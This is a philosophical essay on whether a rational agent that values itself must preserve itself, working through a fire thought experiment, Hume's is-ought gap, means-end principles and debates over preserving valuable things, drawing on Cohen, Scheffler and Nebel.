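# Does a rational agent that values itself have to preserve itself?

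## The question and its terms

Self-preservation means acting so that one continues to exist. Most living things do this without reflection, but an agent that can reason may also ask whether it should, and why. One natural argument is that the agent is worth something, so it should keep itself in existence. Whether that follows is a question for moral philosophy, which studies value and obligation, and for decision theory, which studies what makes preferences and choices rational.

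Suppose an agent correctly believes that it is valuable. It learns that a fire will destroy it within the hour. It knows it could walk away without making anyone worse off, but it stays where it is. Has it made a mistake in reasoning?

The agent's loss does not by itself show that it has made an error, though it may have. It holds no false belief, and its preferences may be consistent, since the description leaves out what they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) presents the normative branch of the subject as a minimal account of rationality, which covers how an agent's attitudes should cohere but not which desires are appropriate. By that standard, the agent has erred only if staying put conflicts with something else it wants or believes. A philosopher with a richer notion of rationality could say instead that the agent has a reason to leave and fails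 to respond to it, but would then have to explain where that reason comes from.

### Agents, preferences and outcomes

In decision theory, an *agent* is an entity, usually a person, that can deliberate and act, such as a commuter choosing between the bus and a taxi. The word has looser and stricter uses, and whether a claim about every agent is true can depend on which use is meant. In a very broad sense, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, things act whenever they affect one another, as a river acts on its banks, but philosophers mostly keep the word for beings that act intentionally. On a view that the entry traces to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, to act intentionally is to act for a reason, and a reason combines a goal with a belief about how to reach it. The commuter might take the taxi because she wants to be at work by nine and thinks that only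 the taxi will get her there. Some philosophers also count simple organisms as agents, even if they have no mental representations. Harry Frankfurt's account requires more, at least of persons, who must also have desires about their own desires.

To have a *preference* is to judge one option more desirable or choice-worthy than another, as the commuter does if she prefers the taxi to the bus. Some economists identify preference with choice itself. On their usage, the agent in the fire preferred to stay because it stayed, and there is little left to ask. Most philosophers treat a preference as a judgement that explains the choice. This allows for an agent that chooses badly by its own standards, a possibility the question about the fire depends on.

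An *outcome* is what an action leads to, described in as much detail as the agent cares about, such as arriving dry and on time but short of cash. A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes to represent an agent's preferences among them and among gambles over them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff gets 1. Bangkok gets 3/4 if she is indifferent between going there for certain and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. The numbers represent the order of her preferences and how far apart the options are for her, not how much the cities or she herself are worth.

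### Ends and means

A thing has *terminal value* for an agent if the agent values it for its own sake, and *instrumental value* if the agent values it because it helps bring about something else. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, describes a man who pockets his car keys because he wants to drive to a supermarket for chocolate. When he hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the chocolate, he takes the keys out again. He wanted the chocolate for its own sake, and once it is gone he no longer wants to carry the keys.

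People handle this distinction without trouble on errands and lose it in abstract discussion, Yudkowsky thinks, partly because English uses "want" for both. So he sets it out as a small decision system with four components: a list of outcomes, a list of actions, a utility function, and a function that gives the probability of each outcome for each action. His example is a sister with pneumonia. The outcomes are that she lives (utility 1) or dies (utility 0). With penicillin she lives with probability 0.9, without it with probability 0.3. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over outcomes, of utility times probability:

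EU(action) = Σ U(outcome) × P(outcome | action)

Outcomes have utility, while actions have expected utility. For example, a system that assigns an expected utility of 0.9 to giving penicillin and 0.3 to not giving it will choose to give it. Yudkowsky compares terminal and instrumental values to whole numbers and floating-point numbers in a programming language that never converts one into the other.

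This simplest version has no instrumental values, because actions lead straight to outcomes. Instrumental values appear when the system represents chains of causes. If state B regularly leads to C, a planner who wants C can save effort by aiming at B first. But B matters only as long as it still leads to C. Someone who needs to get into his car does not tear the door off with a steam shovel, although that would also get him in. And if the brother came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, he would stop wanting to give it, even though his utility function had not changed. *Terminal vs Instrumental*, a short entry on the forum LessWrong, cautions that adding up instrumental values may count the same good more than once, as it would if the man credited the value of the chocolate to the keys, then to the car, then to the drive.

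Yudkowsky argues that an agent that cares only about spreading its genes would still eat to survive, even without a terminal value for eating. People sometimes suppose it would starve, but he notes that drivers open car doors without having a terminal value for opening them.

Justifications that run from means to ends have to stop somewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the example of helping people in need, which may be good because it meets their needs, which may in turn be good because it pleases them. At some point the answer is that something is just good. Many authors call such value "intrinsic", but Korsgaard (2012) warns in *Two distinctions in goodness* that this confuses the contrast between ends and means with the contrast between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness. Nebel's *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (2021) uses an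 example that illustrates the difference, a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. A collector may treasure the dress as an end, even though its value is extrinsic because it comes from the dress's connection with her rather than from anything in the cloth. Calling a value "terminal" means only that it is held as an end rather than as a means.

A *postulate* is a value that the agent does not derive from anything else it values. A *conclusion* is what the agent works out that it ought to do, given its postulates and beliefs. The brother's postulate is his sister's life, and from that and his beliefs about penicillin he concludes that he ought to give it to her. For the agent in the fire, "I ought to get out" would be a conclusion, and the question is which postulates and beliefs lead to it.

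### Terminal values as axioms

The word "postulate" comes from geometry, and people often compare terminal values with axioms, a comparison that has some merit. Nobody can derive Euclid's parallel postulate from his other axioms, and the brother may have no further value to cite when asked why he wants his sister to live. That doesn't make either one mysterious. We can state the parallel postulate and see what follows from it, and a biologist or a biographer might explain how the brother came to care about his sister, even though he has no justification for it from his other values.

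Terminal values differ from axioms in how they can conflict. An axiom holds everywhere in its system, so it cannot be outweighed, and two axioms that contradict each other make the system useless, since in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. But a man with two sick sisters and one dose of penicillin can value each sister's life for its own sake without being inconsistent. He weighs one value against the other, and the one he sacrifices is still terminal. A terminal value is therefore not necessarily the most important one. A person may love chocolate for its own sake and give it up to keep a job that she values only for the money, because the money buys things she cares about more.

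Conclusions also differ from theorems in that new information can overturn them, as news about penicillin could overturn the brother's. And a geometer can write down the axioms before starting work, while people mostly cannot list their terminal values. Yudkowsky thinks that we have to discover them by imagining dilemmas, and that we often get the answer wrong. So even an agent that had its own survival as a terminal value would not have to preserve itself in every case, because it would weigh survival against its other values.

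### Four readings of "values itself"

An agent that values itself may be doing any of these:

1. It believes that it is valuable.
2. It cares about itself.
3. It wants its life to go well.
4. It wants to exist.

In other cases, a person can easily believe that a thing is valuable without caring about it. In *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, Kubala (2017) borrows an example from Sigrún Svavarsdóttir in which a person judges the Icelandic sagas valuable but lacks the emotional and motivational investment needed to value them. Kubala also discusses Samuel Scheffler's account, on which valuing something for its own sake requires believing it good or worthy, being open to a range of emotions about it, experiencing those emotions as appropriate, and tending to treat facts about it as reasons for action. The person in the saga example meets only the first condition. Kubala does not think this is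 necessarily irrational, because we have limited time and feeling but can in principle judge any number of things valuable.

That explanation works better for sagas than for selves, since an agent has plenty of time to get acquainted with itself. Indifference to oneself may need another explanation. Some philosophers would also refuse to separate valuing something from believing it valuable; Kubala quotes Michael Smith's claim that "valuing is believing valuable". Kubala argues that people can also value something without believing it valuable. His character Rafael thinks professional sport worthless, but moves to Munich during a football tournament and ends up following the matches and grieving over the defeats, without embarrassment and without changing his opinion of football. A person might be attached to himself in the same way.

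The belief "I am valuable" can also mean more than one thing. It may mean that the world is better for having me in it, or that I am worth caring about for my own sake. Nebel calls the second kind of value *status-value* and distinguishes it sharply from any amount of goodness that one might bring about. On his view, pleasure is good to have but lacks status-value, because we care about it for the sake of whoever feels it.

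Wanting one's life to go well is different again, because it concerns what is *good for* oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of John, a villain in good health. His health is good for him, but one can consistently think it bad that he has it. John could even agree and still want to stay healthy. Wanting a good life also doesn't settle how long a life to want. One patient may judge that another year would spoil a life that has gone well so far, while another may want the year whatever it is like.

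Only the neighbour clearly wants to exist. If the agent in the fire also wants to exist, and nothing it gains by staying matters as much to it, then staying is irrational according to decision theory, because the agent has chosen what it prefers less. It is harder to show that staying is irrational for an agent that values itself in one of the other senses.

### Three routes to "I ought to preserve myself"

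**Route one: from valuing oneself**

1. I value myself.
2. What one values, one has reason to keep in existence.
3. So I have reason to keep myself in existence.
4. Nothing outweighs that reason.
5. So I ought to preserve myself.

The fourth line is needed because I can have a reason to do something without it being what I ought to do. For example, I have some reason to finish my coffee even when I ought to run for the train. The second line is a *bridge premise*, which connects a claim about value to a claim about what to do. Nebel compares three versions of it, which start from different senses of valuing. G. A. Cohen held that we have reason to preserve any existing thing that is valuable as more than a means. If the agent in the fire has that kind of value, it has a reason to preserve itself however it feels about itself. Scheffler's version covers things that are worth valuing and that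 we do in fact value, so it gives no reason to an agent that thinks highly of itself but does not care about itself. Nebel's own proposal covers things with status-value, and supports preserving them when and because their preservation is good for them. All three versions are meant to hold even if something just as valuable would replace the thing.

**Route two: from any goal at all**

1. I have a goal.
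2. My survival makes it likelier that the goal comes about.
3. One ought to do what makes one's goals likelier, unless it costs more than it gains.
4. My survival costs less than it gains.
5. So I ought to preserve myself.

Here the agent need not value itself in any sense. In the example of the sister with pneumonia, suppose only her brother can give her the penicillin. Her chance of living is 0.9 if he survives to treat her and 0.3 if he dies first. If his utility depends only on her, and is 1 if she lives and 0 if she dies, then his survival is worth 0.6. He values it only as a means to hers, as a man who wants chocolate values the car keys he needs to go and get it.

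**Route three: from being an agent**

1. I am an agent.
2. Nothing can be an agent without already valuing its own existence.
3. What an agent must value in order to be an agent, it ought to act on.
4. So I ought to preserve myself, at least where nothing else that binds me as an agent tells against it.

This is a form of *constitutivism*, the view that some norms bind every agent because following them is part of being an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action discusses the related question of whether action has a constitutive aim, an aim it has just by being intentional. Adrian Piper gives a strong version of the second line in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*. She says that what she calls literal self-preservation is "a necessary condition that any choice presupposes" and is never itself the object of a choice. On her view, an agent's preferences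 must be consistent with its disposition to preserve itself, but the reverse is not required.

Another version begins from the regress of ends. In *Is Life the Ultimate Value?*, Moen quotes Aristotle's remark that desire would be "empty and futile" if we chose everything for the sake of something else, and cites the novelist and philosopher Ayn Rand's claim that only an ultimate end makes values possible. To conclude that an agent must preserve itself, one must also assume that its own life is the ultimate end.

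The premises meet their tests in the following sections.

| Section | What it tests |
|---|---|
| From "this is valuable" to "I ought to do this" | Route one: whether a belief about value can yield an ought without a bridge premise |
| Does valuing a thing give a reason to keep it in existence? | Route one: the bridge premise, in the versions of Cohen, Scheffler and Nebel |
| Respecting oneself and staying alive | Route one: whether the bridge premise holds when the proper response to one's value is respect |
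| What a utility function says about the agent's own death | Whether coherent preferences must rank survival above death, which also bears on the costs and gains in route two |
| Survival as a means to other goals | Route two: that survival makes the agent's goals likelier, and at an acceptable cost |
| Preserving the agent, its goals or a successor | Route two: that the survivor has to be the agent itself |
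| Arguments that every rational agent must value its own existence | Route three: that agency requires valuing one's existence, and that an ought follows |
| Whether a wish to survive has to be built in | Whether survival must be a postulate or can be a conclusion only |

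## From "this is valuable" to "I ought to do this"

An agent that reasons from "I am valuable" to "I ought to preserve myself" moves from a belief about worth to a conclusion about action. Philosophers have doubted that beliefs alone can lead to such a conclusion since the Scottish philosopher David Hume published *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Two passages in the *Treatise* bear on the agent in the fire. Discussions often treat them as the same point, but one is about inference and the other is about preference.

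### Hume on "ought" and on preference

Hume, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, complains that writers on morality start with statements about God or human affairs, joined by "is" and "is not", and then switch without warning to "ought" and "ought not". He thinks "ought" expresses a new relation, and he asks for an explanation of how anyone could deduce it from entirely different relations, which "seems altogether inconceivable" to him. He doesn't prove that the deduction is impossible, though many philosophers cite the passage as a proof. The philosopher Max Black later named the supposed ban "Hume's Guillotine".

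Hume's passage on preference comes earlier in the *Treatise*, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*. He argues that a passion, his word for a desire or emotion, can be unreasonable in only two ways. It may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, or it may lead someone to choose means that will not achieve the end. Even then, strictly speaking, only the judgement is unreasonable. So he says that a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched does not go against reason. Nor is it contrary to reason to choose "my total ruin" to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness, an example closer to the case of the agent in the fire, or to prefer what one admits to be one's lesser good. On Hume's view, then, if the agent grants that leaving the fire would be better for it and stays anyway, its preference is not contrary to reason.

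Hume bases this conclusion on a claim about what passions are. A belief can be false because it represents the world. He thinks a passion represents nothing, so a man's anger can no more be false than his height can. Many later philosophers find this hard to accept, since anger is usually directed at somebody. But his conclusion may hold even if passions do represent things, because wanting the world to be a certain way is different from claiming that it is.

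Hume holds that actions can be praiseworthy or blameworthy but not reasonable or unreasonable, so he could still condemn the man who saves his finger. He can also explain why staying in the fire looks like bad reasoning. He counts the love of life among the calm desires, which stir so little feeling that people mistake them for reason. A reader who is sure that the agent has made a logical error may just be noticing how much they themselves would want to get out.

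### From fact to value and from value to action

The argument from "I am valuable" to "I ought to preserve myself" is the second step of a longer one. The agent may have first concluded that it is valuable from facts about itself, for example that it can think and suffer and that others enjoy its company. The first step crosses a gap between fact and value, and the second crosses a gap between value and action.

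On Charles Pigden's reading of Hume in *Hume on Is and Ought*, the agent still faces Hume's problem even though "I am valuable" is already a claim about value. Pigden takes Hume to rely on a general principle of logic, that the conclusion of a valid argument cannot introduce subject matter missing from its premises. He points out that nobody can derive a substantive conclusion about hedgehogs from premises that don't mention hedgehogs. "I am valuable" does not contain the word "ought", so the agent cannot derive an "ought" from it by logic alone, whether or not the claim is a statement of fact.

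The principle needs a small qualification, because logic lets anyone add an unrelated alternative to a statement with "or". From "I am valuable" it follows that either I am valuable or I ought to leave the building, but it also follows that either I am valuable or I ought to stay. Pigden proved that whenever the conclusion of a valid argument contains material that isn't in the premises, that material can be replaced with anything else of the same grammatical type and the argument will still be valid.

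Some arguments work because of what their words mean. Pigden notes that "Fritz is a bachelor, so Fritz has no wife" is not valid by its logical form. It becomes valid if we add the premise that no bachelor has a wife, which is true by definition. If a similar definition linked "valuable" to "ought", the agent could reach its conclusion without assuming anything controversial. *Semantic Autonomy* is Pigden's name for the claim that no such definitions link the non-moral to the moral, and he thinks it is much more open to dispute than the claim about logic.

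A definition of "moral" probably could not achieve much. In *The Triviality Of The Debate Over "Is-Ought" And The Definition Of "Moral"*, Peter Singer imagines Jack trying to persuade Bill to give money to famine relief instead of buying a Mercedes. If "moral" is defined as whatever best reduces suffering and increases happiness, impartially assessed, Jack can prove that Bill morally ought to give, but Bill can answer that he is not interested in morality. If a person's moral principles are instead defined as whichever principles he lets override the rest, Bill cannot dismiss his moral principles, but he can deny that facts about famine have any bearing on them. Persuading Bill is equally hard either way, and Jack would have to use much the same appeals to sympathy or to the satisfactions of a less selfish life.

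The same goes for "valuable". If it means having certain capacities, such as thought and feeling, the agent in the fire can establish that it is valuable and still ask why it should do anything about it. If calling something valuable means giving it weight in one's choices, an agent that believes itself valuable will tend to leave the fire, but it isn't obliged to believe itself valuable, whatever capacities it has.

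Hume saw the gap between value and action too. He writes, "'Tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it". He says that anyone who thinks moral truths bind every rational mind must show that knowing them necessarily moves every well-disposed mind, however much such minds differ in other respects. He thinks nobody can show this, because we can learn what causes what only from experience. Constitutivists reply that being an agent connects knowing these truths with being moved by them. Other philosophers look for a bridge premise, and three candidates are well known.

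### Producing the most good

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore defined a person's duty as the action that will cause more good to exist in the universe than any alternative. This definition would give the agent the link it needs between value and duty, but it fails the test Moore used on definitions of "good". He argued that "good" can't mean "pleasant" because we can sensibly ask whether something pleasant is good. Similarly, a surgeon who could save five patients by killing one can accept that this would produce the most good and still sensibly ask whether she ought to do it. In *Ethics* (1912), Moore kept the principle but no longer offered it as a definition. That makes it a substantive moral claim, which someone can deny without misusing any words.

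Suppose Moore's principle is true, and suppose that "I am valuable" means that the world is better with the agent in it. Nobody loses anything if the agent leaves the building, so leaving produces more good than staying. Moore's principle then implies that the agent ought to leave, which takes the argument from value to an ought.

But the principle gives the agent no special role in its own rescue. Suppose the agent's continued existence would add 10 units of good. A passer-by who could pull the agent out without losing anything would have the same duty to do so as the agent has to walk out. If the agent could save something worth 12 by staying to hold a door open, it ought to stay. If the agent had to die for something else worth 10 to come into existence, the two outcomes would be equally good and it could choose either. The principle also leaves out Nebel's status-value, which is not an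 amount of good that can be added to a total.

### Having properties that give reasons

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argued that to be valuable is to have other properties that give people reasons to respond in various ways. A resort's pleasantness is a reason to visit it, and calling the resort good reports that there are such reasons without adding another. He thought these responses vary with the thing valued and don't always involve producing more of it. Someone who values friendship has reason to be loyal to her friends, and she would have misunderstood friendship if she betrayed one friend to make two new ones.

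If Scanlon is right, the agent in the fire doesn't need an extra premise to get from its value to a reason, because being valuable consists in having properties that give somebody a reason to do something. But these might be reasons for other people not to harm it or lie to it, or reasons for it not to humiliate itself. To find out whether they include a reason to prolong its own existence, the agent has to look at the properties themselves. It can't settle this by reflecting that it is valuable, since on this account it is valuable only because its properties give somebody reasons of some kind.

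Even if there is such a reason, the argument still needs the premise that nothing outweighs it. That premise is easy to grant in the fire example, where the agent gives up nothing by leaving, but not in general.

### Willing the means to one's ends

Immanuel Kant held in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that whoever wills an end also wills the necessary means in his power, so far as reason governs his actions. The principle doesn't mention value. If the agent in the fire is the brother, the only person who can give his sister penicillin, and he wills her recovery, he must will his own escape, whatever he thinks of himself. If he has no end that requires him to be alive, the principle does not require him to leave, even if he thinks he is the most valuable thing in the world.

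Stephen Finlay's *Against All Reason?* contrasts two views of where an "ought" comes from. Followers of Hume hold that it comes from how a person's desires relate to the world, and that people can at most discover it by reasoning. Rationalists in Kant's tradition hold that it is a command of reason that does not depend on desire. So an agent with no relevant desire has no reason to leave on the Humean view, but may have one on the Kantian view.

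#### Black's chess argument

Max Black used the link between means and ends to attack the ban he had named. His example, in "The Gap Between 'Is' and 'Should'" (1964), involves two world-class chess players and goes roughly like this:

1. Fischer wants to checkmate Botvinnik.
2. The only way for him to do it is to move his queen.
3. So Fischer should move his queen.

Both premises look like statements of fact, and a spectator who accepted them but advised another move would seem confused. The same argument can be made about the fire. The agent wants to go on existing and can do so only by walking out, so it should walk out. If this argument works, the agent can reach its conclusion without any premise about its own worth.

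An obvious reply is that Black's argument omits the premise that one should do whatever is the only way to get what one wants. Once that premise is added, the argument no longer relies on facts alone. A defender of Black could say that the premise is true by definition, like "no bachelor has a wife", and so doesn't need to be stated. But the premise doesn't seem true, let alone true by definition. If a poisoner wants his surviving victim dead and a second dose is the only way to kill him, few people would say without qualification that the poisoner should give it.

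They might say that he should give it *if he is to succeed*. This suggests that the "should" in Black's conclusion is relative to an aim. Pigden makes a similar point with a different chess example. When Carlsen puts Anand in check, Anand ought to move his king, block the attack or take the attacking piece, but only according to the rules of chess. The rules don't settle whether Anand ought to go on playing. In the same way, the agent in the fire should leave if it is to survive, but we still need to know whether it should survive.

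Pigden directs this criticism at John Searle, who tried to refute the ban in the same year as Black. In *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"* (1964), Searle argued that if Smith has promised to pay Jones, it follows that Smith ought to pay him. Judith and James Thomson objected that this holds only if other things are equal, and that saying they are equal is already a moral claim. Pigden adds an objection from R. M. Hare, that the ought holds only within the practice of promising. Suppose the agent in the fire has promised to give evidence in court tomorrow. By the rules of promising, it ought to stay alive for the hearing. That would be an ought of self-preservation, but it would come from the promise and lapse when the hearing ended.

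Another objection is that Black misstated Hume's thesis. David Stove, in *On Hume's Is-Ought Thesis*, takes the thesis to be that no *ethical* statement follows from a factual one. Black took it to be that only factual statements follow from factual statements, which is a much stronger claim and easier to refute. Advice to move a queen might be a counterexample to Black's version but not to Hume's, because the advice isn't ethical. The narrower reading is awkward for anyone who wants to use Hume against self-preservation, since "I ought to get out of here" may not be an ethical statement either. For an agent with no duties to anyone, it looks more like prudence, and Hume's remarks on preference are then more relevant than his remarks on "ought".

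Magnus and Mandle doubt that logic can settle whether an argument like Black's has a missing premise. We can describe our practice of reasoning so that the step from wanting to "should" is a permitted inference, or so that it always requires a normative premise, and they think the choice is practical. They seem right about how we can describe the reasoning, but turning the premise into a rule of inference does not make it any more plausible in the case of the poisoner.

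#### Take the means or drop the end

A better response to the poisoner is to change what the principle requires. Let E(m) stand for "the agent has an end that only action m will achieve", and let O stand for "the agent ought to see to it that". The principle then has two possible forms:

- Narrow scope: E(m) → O(m)
- Wide scope: O(E(m) → m)

In the narrow-scope form, anyone who has the end ought to take the means, so the poisoner ought to give the second dose. In the wide-scope form, which John Broome has defended, the poisoner ought to avoid having the end without taking the means. He can comply by giving the dose or by giving up the murder.

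Much of the case for wide scope comes from the worry that merely having an end cannot create a reason. A man who decides on a whim to swim the English Channel in January does not gain a reason to get into the water just by deciding. If he did, people could create a reason to do anything by deciding to do it, which philosophers call *bootstrapping*. The narrow-scope principle would also make an agent's reasons to stay alive strangely easy to lose, since if they came only from wanting to survive, the agent could get rid of them by no longer wanting to.

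The wide-scope principle avoids this, but it no longer implies that the agent in the fire ought to leave. Nothing about O(m) follows from O(E(m) → m) and E(m). Deriving O(m) in standard logics of "ought" also requires O(E(m)), which here means that the agent ought to have survival as an end. Proving that would be as hard as proving that it ought to preserve itself.

Pigden describes Gerhard Schurz's proof that even a logic with special rules for "ought" cannot derive a substantive ought from purely factual premises if it has no principle in which the same letter appears both inside and outside the scope of O. The narrow-scope principle is of this kind, because m appears on both sides of the arrow but is inside O on only one, whereas everything in the wide-scope principle is inside O. So of the two, only the narrow-scope form could take the agent from a fact about its aims to an ought, and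 the poisoner example makes that form hard to believe.

Wide scope also has critics, including Niko Kolodny and Mark Schroeder, who think it treats different ways of complying too much alike. Broome's requirement concerns what people intend and believe. A woman who intends to be in Paris tonight, and believes that she must buy a ticket to get there, can satisfy it by intending to buy the ticket or by giving up her intention to go. She can also persuade herself, against all the evidence, that she won't need a ticket, which looks like wishful thinking. Defenders can answer that the requirement covers only coherence and that she violates other norms, about evidence. That answer is reasonable, but it confirms how little the requirement demands. An agent that intends to survive the fire but knowingly sits still is incoherent, and it could become coherent by giving up its intention to survive.

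### Two agents who agree about their worth

Imagine that two people, Ann and Ben, are in the burning building. They have the same beliefs about their own worth, and both are right that they are valuable. They also agree that the fire will kill them and that leaving would cost nobody anything. Ann gives her existence some weight when she chooses, and Ben gives his none. Suppose that everything else they care about is worth 50 to each of them whether they live or die, and that Ann's survival is worth a further 10 to her:

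| | Leave | Stay |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 60 | 50 |
| Ben | 50 | 50 |

Ann leaves. Ben has no preference, so he can stay without choosing something he prefers less. If the comfort of his chair is worth 1 to him, he will prefer to stay.

Ben is not irrational by the standard of coherence. He passes both of Hume's tests, because he isn't relying on a false belief or using means that defeat his ends. He also doesn't violate either form of the means-end principle, since survival isn't one of his ends and none of his ends require it.

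He isn't mistaken about value either, because he shares Ann's beliefs about it and hers are true. Some people with severe depression seem to believe that their lives are worth something even though the belief no longer moves them to do anything. This counts against the objection that Ben doesn't really share Ann's beliefs because nobody believes himself valuable unless the belief moves him to look after himself. Michael Smith has defended a more cautious view, on which a person who judges that an action is right is either moved to do it or practically irrational. This doesn't apply to Ben, who has judged that he is valuable but not that leaving is right.

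If Ben also believed that he ought, all things considered, to walk out, it would be irrational for him to stay in his chair. Hume would still find no conflict with reason, but it is hard to agree with him here. Ben's choice would contradict his own conclusion about what to do, and Scanlon treats a failure to respond to what one judges to be a reason as the clearest case of irrationality. Ben's belief in his own worth would not be enough to make staying irrational without this further belief about what he ought to do.

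Ben could also be right about his value but wrong about his reasons. If some bridge premise is true, he may have a reason to leave that he has failed to notice. Moore's principle would give him such a reason if his survival made the world better. Scanlon's account would allow for one but wouldn't settle whether he has it. The most helpful premise would be that valuable things give us reason to keep them in existence.

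## Does valuing a thing give a reason to keep it in existence?

People usually look after what they value, as a library does when it controls the humidity around a treasured manuscript. But they also value bonfires and conversations without trying to make them last for ever. If valuing a thing always gives a reason to keep it in existence, then an agent that values itself has a reason to preserve itself. It helps to test this premise on statues, colleges and pleasures first, because few people can think about their own survival without already wanting it.

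### Valuing a thing and wanting it to last

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler argued that many of the things we care about would matter less to us if we stopped believing that human beings would go on existing after our deaths. One lesson he drew is that there is "something approaching a conceptual connection" between valuing a thing and wanting it preserved, as Cholbi reports in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality* (2015).

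If the connection were fully conceptual, like the one between being a bachelor and being unmarried, nobody could value a thing without wanting it to last. Scheffler doesn't go that far. In an earlier paper, which Matthes (2013) quotes in *Engaging with the Past*, he asks how anyone could count as valuing things while hardly ever seeing a reason to keep them going. It would be hard to make sense of someone who claimed to value many things but never did anything for any of them. But a woman who tends her garden and her friendships can let the tide take her sandcastle and still be someone who values things. The agent in the fire could likewise look after everything it values except itself.

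Scheffler thinks that valuing a thing involves being emotionally attached to it and seeing oneself as having reasons to act in certain ways towards it. Nebel shows how this could lead to a reason to preserve:

1. To value a thing is partly to see oneself as having reasons to respond to it in certain ways.
2. Those ways include preserving it.
3. If the thing is worth valuing, one really has those reasons.
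4. So one has reason to preserve whatever one values that is worth valuing.

The third line does not cover people who treasure something worthless, since they may think they have reasons that they don't have. The second line is easier to doubt, because the fitting response depends on the thing valued. For example, someone who values a friend has reason to visit him in hospital, and someone who values a joke has reason to tell it.

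Scheffler also holds that attachment requires acquaintance, and that nobody can be acquainted with something that has never existed. A couple who value their house can't yet value the better house a builder could put in its place, even if they would come to love it just as much. So on his account, valuing favours what already exists over what might replace it.

### Keeping what exists when something better could replace it

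In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. He thinks we can value a thing as the particular thing it is, or because of its special relation to us. He adds that we have to accept some things as given.

The first of these ideas has had the most attention. Suppose a sculptor can make a slightly better statue only by destroying a fine one. Cohen thinks that anyone who happily makes the exchange treats the first statue as a mere vessel for beauty. Nebel agrees that this is the wrong way to care about a statue, although it is a good way to care about money. If you lose a ten-dollar bill and find another, you have nothing to regret.

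But he doubts that caring about the thing itself rules out an exchange. Suppose the collector who treasures Princess Diana's dress loses it while acquiring another of hers that is just as valuable. It isn't obvious that he has more reason for regret than he would if he valued the dresses only as a means to something else. Scheffler's example of a painter called Jill supports the same doubt. She wants to paint new pictures but doesn't much care about preserving art. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, extends the example by imagining that Jill destroys one of her own pictures to make another that she knows will be worse. She can't be doing this to increase the value in the world, since the new picture is worse, but she doesn't share Cohen's wish to keep the old one either.

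It is also unclear whether Cohen's examples involve any sacrifice of value. He wanted All Souls, his old Oxford college, to keep some of its traditions even if reform would bring it closer to a modern research university. Sass points out in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism* that a consequentialist, who judges actions by how much value they produce, might also want to keep them. A thing's history can add to its value, as with the pen Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation, and the traditions may also be good for morale. If they are worth more overall than the reforms, keeping them needs no special principle.

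Sass thinks that a special reason would show up as a difference between preserving a thing and creating it. Imagine a town that must choose between a cathedral and a theme park, where the reasons have these weights:

| | Reason to create it | Reason to preserve it |
|---|---|---|
| Cathedral | 90 | 98 |
| Theme park | 95 | 95 |

If neither the cathedral nor the theme park exists, the town should build the theme park. If the cathedral is already standing, the town should keep it, because keeping it is worth 98 and replacing it is worth 95. Sass attributes the difference to the respect we owe to cultural heritage. Knocking down a war memorial to make room for a theme park would insult the dead, while choosing to build the theme park instead of a new memorial might not.

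That explanation does not carry over easily to an agent, since most people are not part of anybody's cultural heritage. Sass mentions a closer case, in which parents have more reason to preserve their child than to create another, even if the new child would be more perfect in every way and they would love it at least as much. He sets this case aside because love may give the parents reasons that other people don't have.

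Quigley describes a purer test, which O'Brien devised in 2022. In one history, a valuable thing has always existed until a certain moment, when it ceases to exist. In the other, it begins to exist at that moment and lasts forever. The thing exists for equally long in both, so anyone who prefers the second history seems to object to destruction as such. Quigley grants that people may have this preference, but doubts that something so abstract could explain why nearly everyone is loyal to what they have. It would seem strange for someone to be willing to trade his home and friends for any small improvement, but not for him to be indifferent between the two histories.

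### Drawings, pleasures and a lost book

Nebel uses *existential conservatism* for the view that we have reason to preserve any existing thing that is valuable as more than a means. He thinks it covers too much, starting with sandcastles and chalk drawings on the pavement. We may be sorry when the rain washes a drawing away, but we have no reason to keep it for as long as possible. Cohen could reply that the drawing would be less valuable if it lasted. But then we would be letting the drawing go to protect its value, and Cohen criticized the sculptor for caring about value instead of the statue. Nebel adds that even if the drawing lost no value by lasting, we would still have no reason to maintain it.

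Pleasure raises a similar problem, because it seems valuable as more than a means, yet someone lying in a warm bath has no reason to hold on to that very sensation if he could have a slightly more pleasant one instead. Tenen (2022), in *How Final and Non-Final Valuing Differ*, makes the same point about a song on the radio, which a listener may value for its own sake while thinking that hearing it again a few minutes later would be just as good. So valuing something as an end does not always involve wanting that particular thing to continue.

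Nebel's third example is the lost second book of Aristotle's *Poetics*. Suppose we find a fake, written by the medieval philosopher Averroes, and could get the original back by destroying it. Existential conservatism gives us a reason to keep the fake but none to recover the original, because only the fake exists. Nebel thinks we should be loyal to Aristotle's book. Quigley agrees that a good theory should favour restoring what we have recently lost, but he objects to how Nebel sets up the test. Aristotle's book is probably worth more than the fake, and that alone could explain why we would want it back. For a fair test, the two would have to be equally valuable.

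Scheffler's view, which Nebel calls *attitudinal conservatism*, handles these cases better. We value the pavement drawing partly as something that will fade. We don't become attached to individual sensations, and we can remain attached to the memory of a book we have lost. But the view covers too little. Nebel does not value opera, but he thinks it would be wrong of him to let it disappear if he could easily prevent that. He thinks the same of great works of art that nobody has ever appreciated, and of planets too distant for anyone to be acquainted with.

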